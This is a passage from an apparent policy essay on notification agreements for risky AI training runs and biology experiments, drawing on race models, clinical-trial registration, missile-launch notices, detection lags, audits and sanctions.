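The danger comes from close races when both teams know everything, and from weak teams that gamble when each knows only its own skill. A weak team can win only if the other is weak too. Widening the range of skill reduces the chance that both teams are weak more than it reduces the chance of a close race, so doubling µ cuts the risk by three-quarters in the third column but by less than half in the fourth.

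In this model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In its simulation with strong enmity, full information is more dangerous than private information only above a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. Below it, where luck matters more, sharing information makes the race safer, because teams that find they are far behind stop cutting corners and teams that find they are close gain less from cutting them.

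Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could forecast when it would finish. On this reasoning, members should share information about their progress more freely when a technology is new, and more carefully when several of them are close to the same result.

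Boasting can also start a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence also overestimated the Soviet programme, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States was close behind when the Soviet Union demonstrated its progress by launching the satellite Sputnik. It responded by reviving a delayed project and launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

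*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's previous actions. A notice showing a member that it is behind could therefore make that member less careful.

In none of these models can a team learn that its design is dangerous, which is the main purpose of a notice. The models are therefore more a further reason to keep forecasts of commercial performance out of what rivals see than an argument against giving notice. Rivals will still learn something about a company's position from the fact that it is about to start a very large training run. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement depends on.

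### What medical journals achieved

Clinical trials provide the best evidence about what persuades researchers to announce their plans. US law required researchers to register some trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website that opened in 2000. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, from May to July 2004 NIH had registered 95% of the required trials it funded, while drug companies had registered only 66% of theirs.

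In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that, from July 2005, its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. ClinicalTrials.gov listed 13,153 trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%.

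Much of this increase was a backlog of older trials, but registration stayed high afterwards. The website had averaged about 50 new trials a week in its first five years. By April 2007 it was gaining more than 200 a week, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*. The rule bound only 12 journals, though many others adopted it.

Drug companies also had a legal reason to become more open, because in 2004 New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable trials of an antidepressant. But Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that registrations rose most sharply at universities before the deadline. Universities had less to fear from such lawsuits, and their researchers care a great deal about publishing, so the journals' rule probably explains much of the change.

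Many of the entries lacked important information. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, looked at 2,670 trials that companies registered during the rush. In 24% of them, the company left blank the primary outcome, the main thing the trial was meant to measure. A company that does this can later pick whichever result looks best. Vague treatment names fell from 10% of company trials to 2%. Similarly, if someone checks only that a notice exists under a notification agreement, some members will send one with almost no information about the main risk.

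Researchers have been much worse at reporting results. Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007), in *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*, described public concern about incomplete and late reporting, and later that year Congress required researchers to post the results of many trials within a year of finishing them. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues at Oxford found that researchers had posted results on time for about 41% of the trials due, and had posted them at all for about 64%. The US Food and Drug Administration could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

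An editor can enforce the journals' registration rule by looking up a registration number. The researcher wants the editor to publish the paper, and cannot fix a missed registration later because the date is part of the rule. To enforce the duty to report results, an official has to find the missing report, open a case and defend the fine. The researcher may also have little left to gain from reporting, especially if the treatment didn't work. An automatic refusal at a point that every project has to pass is therefore likely to work better than a large penalty that someone has to decide to impose.

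### Who could do the same for AI and biology

Esvelt thinks that journals, funders, policymakers, patent holders and especially universities could change the incentives for gene drive researchers. Most of them could ask for proof that a project was announced as easily as an editor asks for a registration number.

In biology, journals are a natural choice for enforcing notification because researchers want to publish. But the horsepox paper was published after other journals had rejected it, so the rule would have to cover most of the journals that a virologist would consider. Journals also see a project only at the end, while funders and universities see it at the start. A university can refuse laboratory space whoever is paying. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may be better placed still, because they could ask for a notice number before filling an order for most of a large virus. The horsepox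 team ordered its fragments by mail. A laboratory that can make its own long DNA would escape this check.

Journals have much less influence over frontier developers, because papers aren't their main product. The nearest equivalent to the DNA supplier is a cloud provider, which rents out computers and knows about a large training run before it begins. A provider could require a notice number before reserving more than an agreed amount of computing. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud providers that also develop AI models, so they would be policing competitors as well as themselves. Other large developers have their own data centres, so a rule for cloud providers would mostly catch smaller companies.

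Large customers have no such conflict. A government department or a bank could require proof of notice in its contracts without having to judge the model itself. This is useful because, as Askell and colleagues point out, buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex AI system is. But customers have no influence over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Insurers can adjust the price of cover instead of only granting or refusing it. The mutual insurer of American nuclear operators already does something similar when it considers safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects power plants, in setting premiums. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so although it has a strong incentive to prevent accidents that cost millions, it has no more incentive to prevent a pandemic than to prevent the largest ordinary claim.

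### Why rivals announce missile launches

Some rivals have exchanged notices for decades without any outside authority. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country. A 1988 agreement extended this to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or submarine. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement on ballistic missile tests in 2005.

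These promises are unusually easy to keep.

| | Missile test | Frontier training run | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see it happen? | Yes, within minutes | They can see the data centre but not what its computers are doing | Usually not before a talk or a paper |
| What does a notice cost? | A short message | Part of a commercial lead | Possibly the credit for the idea |
| What might silence lead to? | A mistaken nuclear attack on the side that launched | Rivals who overestimate the company's progress and hurry | Usually nothing, for the laboratory |
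| Does the notice invite objections? | No | Yes | Yes |

A country that didn't announce a missile launch would be caught almost at once and would be the first to suffer if the launch were misunderstood. Neither is true of an AI company or laboratory that doesn't announce a project. Countries that receive missile notices also have no right to ask for a delay. Rivals might be willing to exchange just dates and locations long before they are willing to answer criticism.

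Even a simple promise to give notice can fail if the notice doesn't reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought they might be seeing an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the Russians concluded that the rocket was no threat. An agreement therefore needs regular tests of whether notices reach the people who would act on them.

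Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares AI with arms control and describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", partly because their inputs have many other uses. The incentive to cheat is also enormous, since whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify each other's promises, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

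Anthropic was discussing a pause, which is harder to verify than a notice. To verify a pause, inspectors have to establish that nobody anywhere is training a model. A company that trains a model usually wants to sell it, and a scientist who builds a virus usually wants to publish a paper, so members can often wait for a project to become public and then check whether a notice preceded it. This method doesn't work for models that stay inside a company, and it may reveal a breach only after the harm is done.

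### How soon a breach has to come to light

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, calculate the longest delay in detecting a breach that an agreement between two AI companies can survive. Each company chooses how fast to improve its models, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the best model gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies can agree to keep pace with safety research, but each can secretly go faster, and the other finds out only after a fixed lag.

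Invented figures can illustrate this. Safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. Profits grow by 65% a year if both companies race and by 28% if both keep pace with safety research. A rival's progress cancels half the growth that a company gets from its own progress. Each company values a profit one year from now at 55% of the same profit today.

| Yearly chance of disaster if the companies race | Longest lag at which they can keep to the slower pace |
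|---|---|
| Below 22% | None |
| 26% | 7 months |
| 33% | 27 months |
| 39% or more | Any |

The companies in this example slow down only when the danger is far higher than most companies would accept in any other business, partly because they care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else. Members also give up much less by sending a notice than by slowing down, so they should comply at lower levels of danger. But when the danger is moderate, a notification agreement probably still depends, as in the example, on how quickly members discover cheating. Even then, both companies may race simply because each expects the other to.

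Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag. These evaluators could learn of an unannounced training run within days and report it if the agreement let them.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that stop permanently. Each company would like the other to stop first, and the sooner it can see a rival stop, the less it loses by waiting. When companies trust each other only moderately, faster detection can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, and the arrangement returns only if detection becomes faster still. Members of a notification agreement might similarly hold back their notices until they have read everyone else's. The intermediary can prevent this by collecting notices up to a fixed date and releasing them together.

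### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor who works from a member's own list of projects will find only the projects the member chose to list. Auditors should instead start from something every project needs. In AI, they can compare the computing a company bought or used with the training runs in its records. In biology, they can compare DNA orders and freezer inventories with the laboratory's notices. If they trace a random fifth of these records, a member that hides one project has a 20% chance of being caught, and one that hides three has a 49% chance. In Fernhill's case, with four more projects to come, even a 20% chance is enough to make honesty the better choice.

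Even without an audit, employees can report a hidden project. Suppose 50 people know that their company has skipped a notice, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, but here it helps the agreement, because one person acting alone can expose the breach. In a small laboratory where only three people know, the chance falls to 6%.

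Among 50 employees, somebody may well misunderstand when notice is required or report a breach out of a grudge, so a report should lead to an audit rather than a penalty. Members should also promise in their employment contracts not to punish anyone for reporting to the intermediary, because the law may not protect such reports. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but a skipped notice doesn't necessarily count as one.

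### Sanctions

Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear and chemical industries. Observers generally consider INPO, the nuclear industry's body, more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor it and impose real sanctions. The industries also differ in other ways, since there are far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies and an accident at one nuclear plant threatens every operator. Still, the comparison gives members a reason to let the intermediary report serious or repeated breaches to a regulator.

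Members can also pay a deposit when they join and lose it if they conceal a project. The less likely discovery is, the larger the deposit must be. If hiding a project is worth 1 million dollars and the chance of being caught is 12.5%, the deposit has to be more than 8 million dollars to deter concealment. This could exclude small laboratories, so basing the deposit on the size of the project would be fairer. An independent body should decide whether a member forfeits it, because competitors who punish one another risk antitrust trouble, as in the Hydrolevel case.

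Expulsion is usually a bad penalty because it turns a careless member into a holdout. Threatening to stop sending notices after a single breach deters cheating in theory, but members also miss notices by accident. If each of five members has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, there is a 23% chance that at least one will, so an agreement that collapsed at the first breach would probably not last long. Askell and colleagues argue that in cooperation generally, some forgiveness stops a mistake or misunderstanding from setting off a cycle of distrust. A member that admits missing a notice should therefore only have to send it at once and accept a standstill on the remaining work. It should lose its deposit only if it hid the project on purpose.
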